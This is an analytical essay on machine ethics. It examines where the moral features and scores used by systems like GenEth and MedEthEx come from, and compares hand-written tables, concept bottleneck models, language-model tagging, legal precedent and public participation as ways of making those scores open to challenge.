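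*Robot Be Good* opens with a more satisfying explanation, in an imaginary scene where two residents want the television remote for different programmes. The robot gives it to one and tells the other that this was fair because he got to watch his favourite show the day before. Neither robot's list of duties includes fairness, though a sidebar in the printed article mentions "a measure of fairness" among the ratings that designers could give a learning program. In the Andersons' format, the principle would receive only a fairness score for each action. The previous day's viewing is the reason for the score, so a robot could mention it only if whatever calculated the score had recorded it.

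### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in computer systems. A company or government may deliberately keep a system secret. The people the system affects may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may be so large and complex, as many machine-learning models are, that even an expert with full access can't follow how it reached a result.

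GenEth does well on all three. Anderson and Anderson published their cases and scores and offered the software as a free download. The software displays each clause in natural language, and its principle for driving has only five clauses. Secrecy is more of a concern with the robots, because a care home could decline to show residents what a doctor had entered about them. But that would be the care home's policy, which it could change.

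An unexplained score doesn't fit any of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. The bale of hay's harm score of 2 is public, easy to understand, and simple for the program to use. A reviewer with complete access to GenEth might still not find out why the ethicist chose that score. She might remember if asked, but a ten-year-old memory is a poor record, and she may never have had a definite reason.

One could fairly call this a missing justification and reserve "opacity" for Burrell's kinds. That would make it clear that releasing more code or simplifying the rule wouldn't help. For the driver, though, the practical difficulty is the same, because he can see that the number is 2 but can't find out whether it should be.

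### What a reader can do with a table

The designers' best defense is that people can read and change a hand-written table. A nurse can test what the −2 on notifying does without knowing why the designers chose it. She can change it to −1, see that warning no longer comes first, and decide whether she wants that. If she thinks reminders do patients good, she can change that score too and compare the results in every situation she considers important. She might find a mistake this way even in a score the designers had justified persuasively.

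By contrast, a neural network's behaviour depends on many weights together, and usually no single weight stands for how much telling a doctor interferes with a patient's autonomy. Changing one weight could alter the robot's behaviour in situations that have nothing to do with medicine. Misselhorn similarly argues that when systems learn morality from examples without explicit rules, it is hard to reconstruct how they reached a decision, and no identifiable component contains their moral capacities. She would confine such systems to tightly controlled laboratory conditions. She criticises the Andersons' work severely but still calls it the most detailed and promising attempt of its kind.

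The reply is more convincing for a single table than for the procedure that produces the tables. The later robot can update its decision about ten times a second, and the scores change whenever a relevant perception does. Editing one cell of the published example corrects only one situation. To change how the robot treats notifying in general, the nurse would have to edit the rule that turns perceptions into scores. She can still read that rule, with some help from a programmer, if the designers wrote it by hand, but if a trained model supplies the scores, she will see 42 clear numbers and won't be able to follow how the model arrived at them.

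## Features supplied by neural networks and language models

A trained model can score each new patient or driver without an ethicist, and it can use more information about a case than ten yes-or-no perceptions. Some models learn to predict features that people have named, while others name the features themselves. Designers might hope that either approach would free them from making the moral judgments in the scores.

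### Networks that predict named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network looks at raw input, such as an x-ray, and predicts a value for each concept on a list that people have drawn up, such as "bone spurs". A smaller model then predicts the answer from those values alone:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, g is the network, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts, f is the smaller model and ŷ is its output. If GenEth worked this way, f would be the principle and g would assign the scores.

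Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. For the x-rays, the network predicted ten concepts that radiologists use, and the smaller model used them to grade the severity of arthritis. The best versions had an average error of 0.418 on that grade, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network that did not use the concepts. For the birds, the network predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the smaller model used them to choose among 200 species. The best version was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

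The design also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. However, a concept bottleneck doesn't guarantee a readable rule. For the birds, f was a simple weighted sum, but for the x-rays it was a small neural network.

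People still chose the concepts and labelled the training examples, as an ethicist does for GenEth, and the network learned to imitate their labels. The bird labels were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues applied the majority label to each whole species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. This does little harm when classifying birds, but a similar clean-up of autonomy scores could give a man who joined a religion last month the same score as a lifelong believer.

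### Scores that carry undeclared information

A predicted concept can also contain information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

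This was possible because the predictions were probabilities. An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability for 4 than one that doesn't, and the second network had learned to use these small differences, which reflect the shape of the digit.

In another experiment, the correct answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two. Given the true values of those two, a network scored 0.875 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to predict the concepts and the answer together, the score was 0.999. The model's values for the two concepts must have carried information about the missing fact.

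For a moral rule, this could hide the kind of gap that GenEth exposes. Suppose the only features are autonomy and one level of speeding, so that GenEth can't fit the verdicts on both the driver speeding to hospital and the driver without an excuse. A network trained on the same verdicts might score speeding at 0.8 when the GPS destination is a hospital and 0.9 when it isn't. A rule that the car takes control above 0.85 would then fit both verdicts. The car's explanation would mention only speeding, and nobody would learn that the feature list had left out the passenger.

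Rounding the scores to whole numbers, as GenEth does, removes many of these small differences. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digits. A care robot's 42 scores could therefore still hold such information after rounding.

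*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak extra information to the rule that uses them, so checking the scores against an ethicist's wouldn't be enough. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage also means that correcting a concept by hand can make the final answer worse, because the corrected value lacks the extra information that the rule had come to depend on.

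A test from November 2026 gives a more encouraging result for one design. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports retraining several models after shuffling the concept labels among the training images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, but an earlier "label-free" model leaked strongly. Label-free models don't need people to annotate every example, a requirement that held back early concept models, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). The label-free model saved the most human work in this comparison, but its scores were also the hardest to trust.

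*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends a degree of leakage, which can make predictions more accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. This may be worthwhile for identifying birds, but it is less so for a moral rule, because the people affected can't dispute a consideration that isn't named as a feature.

### Language models that list what is at stake

A language model can propose the features itself from a written description. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a program that makes moral judgments. For each situation, the researchers asked GPT-4 to list the relevant values, rights and duties, explain each one, and label whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either. This produced 218,000 entries for about $1,044.

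One situation resembles GenEth's hospital case. Someone drives 50 miles per hour over the limit to get his wife to a hospital. GPT-4 listed eight considerations:

| Supports speeding | Opposes speeding |
|---|---|
| well-being | safety |
| right to healthcare | respect for the law |
| duty to protect one's family | right to safety |
| | duty to obey the law |
| | duty to drive responsibly |

The explanation of the right to safety mentions other drivers and pedestrians, whom GenEth's ethicist could easily overlook. This breadth is an advantage. Sorensen and colleagues thought they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but that GPT-4's lists often covered more. In one study in *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people compared models' answers about moral vignettes with human answers, and no model was significantly worse than people at identifying morally salient features. However, someone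 has already selected the facts in a vignette, whereas a car would have to select them itself.

Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on GPT-4's entries. It gives each consideration v a relevance R and a direction V for an action a. To reach an overall judgment, it multiplies the two and adds up the results:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The sum is easy to read, and a user can remove a value by setting its weight to zero. But the total depends on how many names the model gives to the same concern. The hospital trip has three considerations in favour and five against, so with equal weights the total would be −2. Listing the wife's need under three more names, such as life, health and compassion, would raise it to +1. The system removes entries with similar wording, but its published output for another driving example still includes both "safety" and "right to safety"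 as separate reasons against.

That example also shows how a direction can be wrong. "Driving at the maximum speed of the road" most naturally means driving at the speed limit, but the system counts the duty to follow traffic laws against it.

A less obvious problem is that the relevance score estimates whether GPT-4 would have mentioned a value. During training, a value counted as relevant if GPT-4 had listed it for the situation, and as irrelevant if it came from the list for a different situation. When Sorensen and colleagues compared the scores with people's judgments of relevance for 700 entries, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.31.

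In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators rated 91% of the entries in GPT-4's lists as good and 87% of the directions as correct. They suggested something missing only 0.35% of the time. But they were reviewing a finished list with explanations, and people who started from the situation alone might have thought of other considerations.

A separate study asked 613 Americans from varied backgrounds whether they personally agreed with the entries. They agreed 81% of the time, but 30% of the time they reported that one of their perspectives was missing. Many didn't say what it was, and some comments didn't fit the categories of values, rights and duties. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of their framework. Adding more entries can't fix it, because the researchers chose those categories before GPT-4 wrote any entries.

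Kaleido responds to relevant changes in a description. If "Leticia kisses Marco" becomes "Leticia kisses Marco when he is sick", health becomes relevant and counts against the kiss. A scorer should respond this way when the facts change, but the example doesn't show whether Kaleido's scores would stay the same if someone described the same facts in different words.

### Tagging clinical cases

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a format very close to MedEthEx's to measure which principles doctors and language models put first. GPT-5.2 wrote clinical dilemmas with two possible recommendations, then tagged each recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Subtracting one recommendation's tags from the other's gives a duty difference from −2 to 2 for each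 principle. A statistical model then fits a weight to each principle from the recommendations a doctor or language model chooses.

The definitions repeat some of MedEthEx's choices. Failing to prevent a foreseeable harm counts as violating non-maleficence, and failing to pursue an available benefit counts as violating beneficence. A language model could therefore count a few lost months of life under both principles, as MedEthEx's ethicist did.

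The format also prohibits tagging two recommendations as violating the same principle. If GPT-5.2 does this, a checking program returns an error with a suggested fix, and the model gets one more try before the program drops the case. GenEth's scores for the bale of hay case, where both actions violate the duty to prevent collisions, would fail this check.

Physicians reviewed 110 of the cases and rejected 60, sometimes because the conflict didn't map clearly onto the four principles. They changed the tags in 18 of the remaining 50. Eight physicians then tagged all 50 again without seeing the existing tags, with two or three physicians on each case. GenEth's evaluation had no test of this kind. On average, two physicians agreed on 59% of the tags, even though all eight had helped to build or approve the cases. Most disagreements were about whether a principle was at stake at all, and the same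 question arises with the zero for harm in the case of the drifting driver.

To account for those disagreements, Chandak and colleagues changed 38 of 400 tags, replacing a tag only when most of the physicians who rated it preferred a different one. They then recalculated the priorities of 12 language models from the same recommendations. Only six models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. The ranking of models by how closely they resembled the physicians changed less. The tags were therefore good enough to compare models with physicians, but not to identify a model's top principle.

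Chandak and colleagues also paraphrased the morally important phrases in each case, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. Three language models' recommendations changed less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the models were given the original wording again. Reversing the meaning of the phrases raised the figure to 23%. This is good evidence that the models' recommendations depend more on content than on wording. But the researchers didn't tag the paraphrased cases again, so the test doesn't show how stable the features are.

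### Features written after the verdicts

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) describes COMETH, a system that learns from ordinary people's judgments. The researchers asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or feel neutral about the actions in 300 short scenarios, which involved acts such as stealing, lying and euthanasia. The system groups scenarios that share an action and received similar judgments. A language model then writes yes-or-no features that distinguish the groups, and a simple model learns how much weight to give each feature. COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly.

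In the published example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night, and 59% of people support the farmer. The features include "Rural barn" and "Late at night", which come from the story. They also include "Armed attacker", although nothing in the story suggests that the stranger has a weapon or is attacking anyone. The label could refer to the farmer, who has a gun, but that would hardly explain why people support him.

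In COMETH, the language model writes these features after the system has sorted the scenarios by people's verdicts. If most scenarios in a group involve self-defence, the model may list an armed attacker as a feature of a story that has none. GenEth's ethicist could make a similar mistake when scoring a case whose verdict she already knows. In COMETH, however, anyone can spot the mistake by comparing the feature with the story.

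The wording of the prompt also affects the features a language model supplies. COMETH uses a language model to name the main action in each scenario before grouping the scenarios. Morlat and colleagues tried five prompts and measured how well the resulting groups matched the intended ones, with 1 as a perfect match. One model scored 0.75 with the prompt that worked best on average and 0.89 with the prompt that worked best for that model. When a prompt asked for a single word, a doctor performing euthanasia was labelled "Administer", which would describe a doctor giving a vaccine equally well.

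### Comparison with a hand-made table

| Source of scores | Who made the choices | What a reader can inspect | Same case, same scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made table | an ethicist or designer | every score, often without reasons | yes, until someone edits it |
| Concept bottleneck model | people who chose and labelled the concepts, then a network | every score, but not everything it carries | yes, for identical input |
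| Sorensen and colleagues | GPT-4, within the researchers' categories | the list, the scores and written explanations | yes, for identical wording |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPT-5.2, then physicians | the tags and their definitions | yes, for stored cases |

With a hand-made table, it is at least clear who chose the scores. In W.D., an early program by the Andersons, the user had to score every duty for every action, according to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). When a language model supplies the scores, the choices are divided between the model, its training data and the person who wrote the prompt. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts moral dilemmas from texts and translates the competing duties into logical formulas for a solver. Whoever wrote the prompt made a moral choice by instructing the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible.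 A model that followed this instruction for the drifting driver would tend to set taking control against leaving him alone, again omitting the option of sounding an alarm.

Language models are most useful for inspection. Kaleido can write a sentence explaining each consideration, which GenEth's driving scores don't have, and people judged about 93% to 95% of the explanations from its two largest versions to be good. Readers can dispute these explanations, but the model produces them separately from the relevance and direction, so they aren't necessarily the reasons for the scores.

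Separating the features from the rule also makes some errors easier to find. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a system for a Dutch law that can cancel transactions harmful to a bankrupt debtor's creditors. A language model assesses whether each legal criterion is met, and a symbolic program applies the law. In one case, all three language models tested marked the debtor's knowledge of the harm as unproven, so the program wrongly concluded that the transaction should stand. A lawyer could trace the mistake to that one criterion and correct it by reading the court's judgment. There is often no such judgment to consult when checking a score for respect for autonomy.

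Consistency is the clearest advantage of a hand-made table. Its scores for a given set of perceptions stay the same until someone changes them, and the change is visible. A company can replace a language model with a new version that behaves differently. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. A model's scores could change in the same way. Designers can avoid this by keeping the old version or storing the scores, though stored scores don't help with a patient nobody has described before.

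For a system like GenEth, small changes in scores matter only if they change which clauses of the principle an action meets. Designers could check for such changes by giving the model several paraphrases of each case, running each paraphrase more than once, and applying the principle to every resulting set of scores. If the advice for a patient changed when "declines" replaced "refuses", they would know that the choice of word was affecting a moral decision.

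## Ways to open features and scores to challenge

People need a way to dispute a score they think is wrong, whether an ethicist or a language model supplied it. Designers could borrow a method from the law, where judges have to reconcile their description of a case with earlier decisions. Designers could also ask the people a system affects which features should count, or test how much the learned rule depends on the scores before anyone relies on that rule.

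### Factors and precedents

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have long built programs that argue from decided cases. Many of these programs describe a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side. CATO, a 1990s program for teaching law students, did this for trade secret disputes. If a bakery sues a former employee for taking a recipe, the steps the bakery took to keep the recipe secret favour the bakery, and the fact that it had shown the recipe to outsiders favours the employee.

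The two sides may disagree about whether a factor applies, and a list of factors settles this no better than a row of scores does. For example, the bakery might say the "staff only" sign on its kitchen door was a security measure, while the employee says it was there to keep customers away from the ovens.

*Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022), by the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, applies legal precedent to machine ethics. A system builds up its norms as people decide one case after another, instead of learning a rule from a batch of verdicts. Canavotto and Horty have extended the method to intermediate factors, which lie between the plain facts and the final outcome. Earlier decisions about when to apply an intermediate factor constrain later ones, just as earlier outcomes do.

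Under this constraint, whoever decides a case states which factors justify the result, and this ranks the stated reason above everything that favoured the other side in that case. Later decision-makers can decide as they like, provided they don't contradict an earlier ranking.

### A committee decides what autonomy requires

MedEthEx records whether a refusal is fully autonomous as a 2 or a 1, and the person who supplies the answer doesn't have to square it with any earlier one. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee instead treats "fully autonomous" as an intermediate factor, and has already decided two cases:

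| Refusal | For full autonomy | Against | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | understands the risk; long-held belief | community would reject the patient | fully autonomous | long-held belief |
| Injection | understands the risk | irrational fear of needles | not fully autonomous | irrational fear |

The first decision ranks a long-held belief above pressure from a community. The second ranks irrational fear above understanding the risk.

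Now the religious man refuses his antibiotic. He understands the risk, he has held his belief for decades, and his community would reject him for taking the drug. A doctor who wants to press him to take it can't cite the community's pressure as a reason to call his refusal less than fully autonomous, since that would rank the pressure above the belief. The doctor would have to find some other factor, such as severe pain, or ask the committee to reverse its ruling.

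A man who joined the religion last month doesn't have a long-held belief, so the first decision doesn't settle his case. The committee can decide it either way, and its answer will then constrain the next doctor.

A committee can provide a check on the scores that MedEthEx lacks by settling what counts as pressure in a low-stakes case, where nobody has a motive to stretch the word. Suppose a woman skips a flu jab because her son can't drive her to the clinic, and the committee decides that this is a fact about her life rather than pressure. If another woman later refuses a hip operation because her son can't look after her, her surgeon will find it harder to call that pressure.

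Precedent also generalizes more cautiously than GenEth to cases nobody has judged. GenEth searches for the most general rule that fits, whereas a precedent binds only where its stated reason applies and the other side has nothing new to add. Many cases therefore stay open until someone decides them. This delay is often acceptable in a hospital, where a decision can wait a day for a committee, but not in a car that is about to hit someone.

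Both methods assume that a factor always favours the same side. Dancy's objection that a reason can change sides therefore applies here too, and the repair is again to split the factor.

Canavotto and Horty's approach is a formal theory with worked examples, and no trial has shown whether doctors could use it. Further work is planned in AXAIS, a project that Horty leads with a logician and an AI researcher. According to WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, the project aims to turn large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can apply and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. WWTF describes acquiring and representing such norms as a central open problem.

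### Where the descriptions end

Deciding autonomy from a person's beliefs and fears still leaves room for dispute, because someone has to judge whether a belief is long-held and whether a fear is irrational. A man whose brother died the day after taking an antibiotic may not think his own fear of antibiotics is irrational.

The committee could give "irrational" its own precedents, with factors such as whether the drug caused the brother's death. The theory has no rule for where this process must stop. In practice, much as in court, it stops when the parties reach descriptions they all accept, such as that the brother took the drug on Monday and died on Tuesday, or when somebody with the authority to end the argument does so.

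I think this is a reasonable answer to the regress, but agreement on the facts doesn't guarantee that they are complete. If nobody on the committee asks whether the patient is contagious, no factor or precedent will cover it. Early mistakes also spread, because one poor decision about long-held beliefs constrains how every later patient with such beliefs is treated. A court can overrule itself only when someone brings it a case, so patients would need a way to bring one.

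### Engineers and their code of ethics

Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO, described in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), keeps more of each story than a set of factors does. It draws on the published opinions of an American engineering society's ethics board. In one case, a lawyer for the owner of an apartment building hired an engineer to inspect the building. The engineer found structural defects that endangered the tenants, and the lawyer told him to keep the defects confidential because of a lawsuit. The board decided that the engineer acted unethically when he complied, because the safety of the public came first.

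A principle such as "the safety of the public" is too abstract to match against a new case. SIROCCO therefore stores the particular facts that the board relied on when it applied a principle, and the order in which they happened. Given a new case, the program suggests provisions of the code and past cases that may be relevant, and leaves the decision to the user. In McLaren's tests, its suggestions matched the board's citations better than those of a text-search program or of a version of SIROCCO without the stored links between principles and facts.

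An engineer who disputes one of these links can read in the board's opinion why it thought the principle applied, but the driver who disputes a harm score of 2 has no comparable explanation to read. SIROCCO needs a good deal of human work to do this, because a person has to rewrite each case in a restricted language with a fixed vocabulary. That person decides which events to include, and SIROCCO can't match a case on a fact the person left out.

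### Asking the public about kidneys

A committee or a professional board may share the blind spots of the ethicist it replaces. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked members of the public to propose the features themselves.

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A program looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets reach the same maximum, so the exchange needs a way to choose among them.

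Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name four attributes of patients that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded attributes that the existing system already used. These categories remained:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
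| Health affected by behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three. They acknowledge that the question gave age as an example, which probably raised its count, and that people may not have thought of attributes that are less medical. Eighteen people mentioned dependents, but the other 82 wouldn't necessarily have rejected that attribute.

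Freedman and colleagues then reduced each category to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A different group of 289 people compared every pair of the eight resulting patients. They tended to prefer a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker who was otherwise healthy. The researchers note that this might not hold for other behaviour, such as drinking soda. So although the public chose the category, the researchers' decision to represent it with alcohol may have affected which patients people preferred.

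The researchers simulated five years of matching 20 times. When ties were broken arbitrarily, about 62% of patients found a match, whatever their profile. When the public's priorities broke them, the overall rate stayed about the same, but patients with the most favoured profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match.

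They also tried an alternative set of weights. The original weights scored the top profile more than four times as high as the next, while the alternative kept the same order but made every gap tiny. The results hardly changed. This is evidence that the exact weights don't need debate, at least while the program uses them only to break ties. The researchers didn't repeat the simulation with different features, which could have changed the order of the profiles.

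### The same feature for different reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their answers. Nearly all of them volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation shouldn't count. They disagreed about dependents, obesity, criminal records and past drinking or smoking.

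Even people who accepted a feature sometimes did so for different reasons. Some thought past drinking mattered because it might predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for their drinking. A single score for drinking would combine a forecast with a judgment of blame, so a patient who had been sober for ten years could reasonably ask which was counting against him.

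The interviews also give some evidence about GenEth's format. Three participants treated having children as a yes-or-no matter. One of them said they weren't weighing one child against two because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". For such a person, only the step from no children to one matters, so someone would have to recode the number of children before GenEth subtracted anything. Other participants counted children only if they were young.

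While explaining their reasoning, four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. That looks to me like a sensible correction, and a survey that recorded only the first answer would have missed it.

### Asking again next week

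People sometimes change their minds without a reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger of their two studies, the 52 participants almost never changed their answers to easy pairs, but they departed from their usual answers to three controversial pairs 12% to 14% of the time. Only five participants gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

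Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. Changes were more common when a person's other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The models are imperfect, and even an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule would have reached only about 89%, but the gap between 80% and 73% is still surprisingly small.

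*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 404 participants, found that answers to repeated pairs varied by 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. Some people relied more and more on their most important feature over the sessions. Others kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave them. The researchers point out that choices alone can't show whether someone has thought harder or got tired. A system should presumably follow changes that come from more thought and ignore those that come from tiredness.

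Participants' accounts of their own decisions didn't always help. Those with the most consistent answers seemed to use only a few features but said that more features mattered.

All these participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, so doctors might be more consistent. The studies also tested choices between patients, whereas an ethicist has to assign scores. Still, they give designers a reason to ask the ethicist for each score twice. A one-point change in an autonomy score can change MedEthEx's advice, and the published papers don't report whether its ethicist would have given the same score a week later. Replacing the ethicist with a public vote wouldn't remove the problem. In one of Boerstler's pairs, one patient got 52.9% of the choices, a majority so small that it might reverse if people were asked again.

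### Matching food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues went further in *WeBuildAI* and let the people who take part in a service build its decision rule. The service was 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and kitchens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

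The project began with 23 participants drawn from staff, volunteer drivers, donors and recipient organisations. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The researchers took the features from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping those that people mentioned often and for which they had reliable data:

- travel time
- size of the recipient organisation
- access to food in its neighbourhood
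- income in its neighbourhood
- poverty rate
- time since its last donation
- number of recent donations
- type of food

Stakeholders had also mentioned how quickly an organisation could distribute food, but this isn't among the eight features. The researchers deliberately left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might indicate the race, gender or age of the people being fed and so lead to biased answers. Staff at the recipient organisations took part in place of the people being fed, partly because those people rarely knew how the food arrived and the charity had no contact details for them.

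Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted a weight to each feature. Participants could then write a scoring rule by hand, answer more comparisons and choose whichever model represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and each ranking counted as a vote. Participants thought the charity's staff should have the most say and gave them 46% of the voting power on average.

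The two methods brought out different priorities in the same person. When one staff member compared pairs, she gave travel time high priority because she was thinking about getting through the day's deliveries. When she wrote a rule, she favoured poverty and income. She eventually chose the model with travel time because she found it more practical. A volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. If a researcher had used only one method and used it only once, either person could have ended up with a model they would later have rejected.

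Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on 1,760 past donations:

| Measure | Staff decisions | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This simulation included only some of the constraints the staff faced, so the real gains might be smaller. It also doesn't show that the eight features were the right ones, since choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more equally.

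People could see each other's models, which bears most directly on hidden judgments. Staff discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She trusted the charity less as a result, but she now had something specific to object to.

### Reasons and second scores

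Designers can also check an ethicist's scores without having anyone else do the scoring, most simply by writing down a reason for each score. The six driving cases have two actions and five duties each, which makes 60 scores, so this would take perhaps a day. For the drifting driver's zero on harm, the reason might be that the road was clear and that the duty covers only imminent harm. A critic could then dispute either claim.

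Machine ethics has tried this only in part, with MedEthEx's published definitions and comments. Written reasons can also be unreliable, because someone who already knows the verdict may write them to fit it. The steady participants who overstated how many features they used were probably sincere. It would help if one person wrote the scores and reasons without knowing the verdict, and another gave the verdict without seeing the scores.

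A further step is to have two people score the same cases independently. Chandak and colleagues tried this with physicians on clinical recommendations, but the published evaluations of MedEthEx and GenEth didn't include it. Having the same person rescore the cases a few weeks later would also show whether that person is consistent.

### Rerunning the learner

Two scorers will disagree on some scores, and a team can find out which disagreements matter by rerunning the learner with the rival scores. This is still only a proposal for GenEth and MedEthEx. The nearest trials are Freedman's test of rival weights and Chandak and colleagues' recalculation with tags that physicians had revised.

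MedEthEx is small enough to test alternative scores by hand. The table compares the published scores with three alternative sets, each of which counts harm and benefit differently in one training case. All four sets fit the four training verdicts. A case is settled if every monotone rule that fits those verdicts gives the same answer for it.

| Coding | Cases settled, out of 18 | Cases left open (refusals not fully autonomous) |
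|---|---|---|
| Published | 16 | some or severe harm, no benefit lost |
| Cancer patient's months count only as some harm | 18 | none |
| Cancer patient's months count only as a large benefit | 14 | some or severe harm, with no benefit or some benefit lost |
| Virus patient's symptoms count only as some harm | 16 | no harm, some benefit lost; severe harm, no benefit lost |

Thirteen of the 18 verdicts stay the same under every coding. Nine of these concern fully autonomous refusals, and they stay the same because none of the rival codings changes an autonomy score. If the religious man's refusal scored 1 instead of 2, no monotone rule would fit the four verdicts. The other four unchanged verdicts are to accept a refusal when nothing is at stake and to try again whenever a large benefit is at stake.

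The remaining five depend on the coding, and in one of them different codings lead to opposite advice. Suppose a refusal would do some harm but lose no benefit. The doctor should try again if the cancer patient's months count only as harm, but should accept the refusal if the virus patient's symptoms count only as harm. Both are ordinary ways to describe an illness. The published principle says to try again, without showing that this advice depends on which description is used. A team that ran this test would know to put that case to several ethicists directly.

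The test can also show when a disagreement about scores doesn't affect the rule. Swapping the harm scores for the pedestrian and the bale of hay doesn't change the final driving rule, so two ethicists who disagree about those scores can still accept it. But it is worth settling whether the drifting driver should score zero on harm, because that score affects which rules the program can learn.

Larger systems have too many combinations of scores to check them all. If each of the 60 driving scores had one plausible alternative, there would be 2⁶⁰ codings, about a billion billion. Moving one score at a time up or down a step takes only 120 reruns, though it would miss cases where two changes affect the results only when made together.

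The best sources of alternative features and scores are probably a second scorer and the people the system affects. A rerun can show what happens if harm to a passenger counts for more, but somebody has to think of letting the car sound an alarm, or of counting privacy, before a rerun can show the effect of either.
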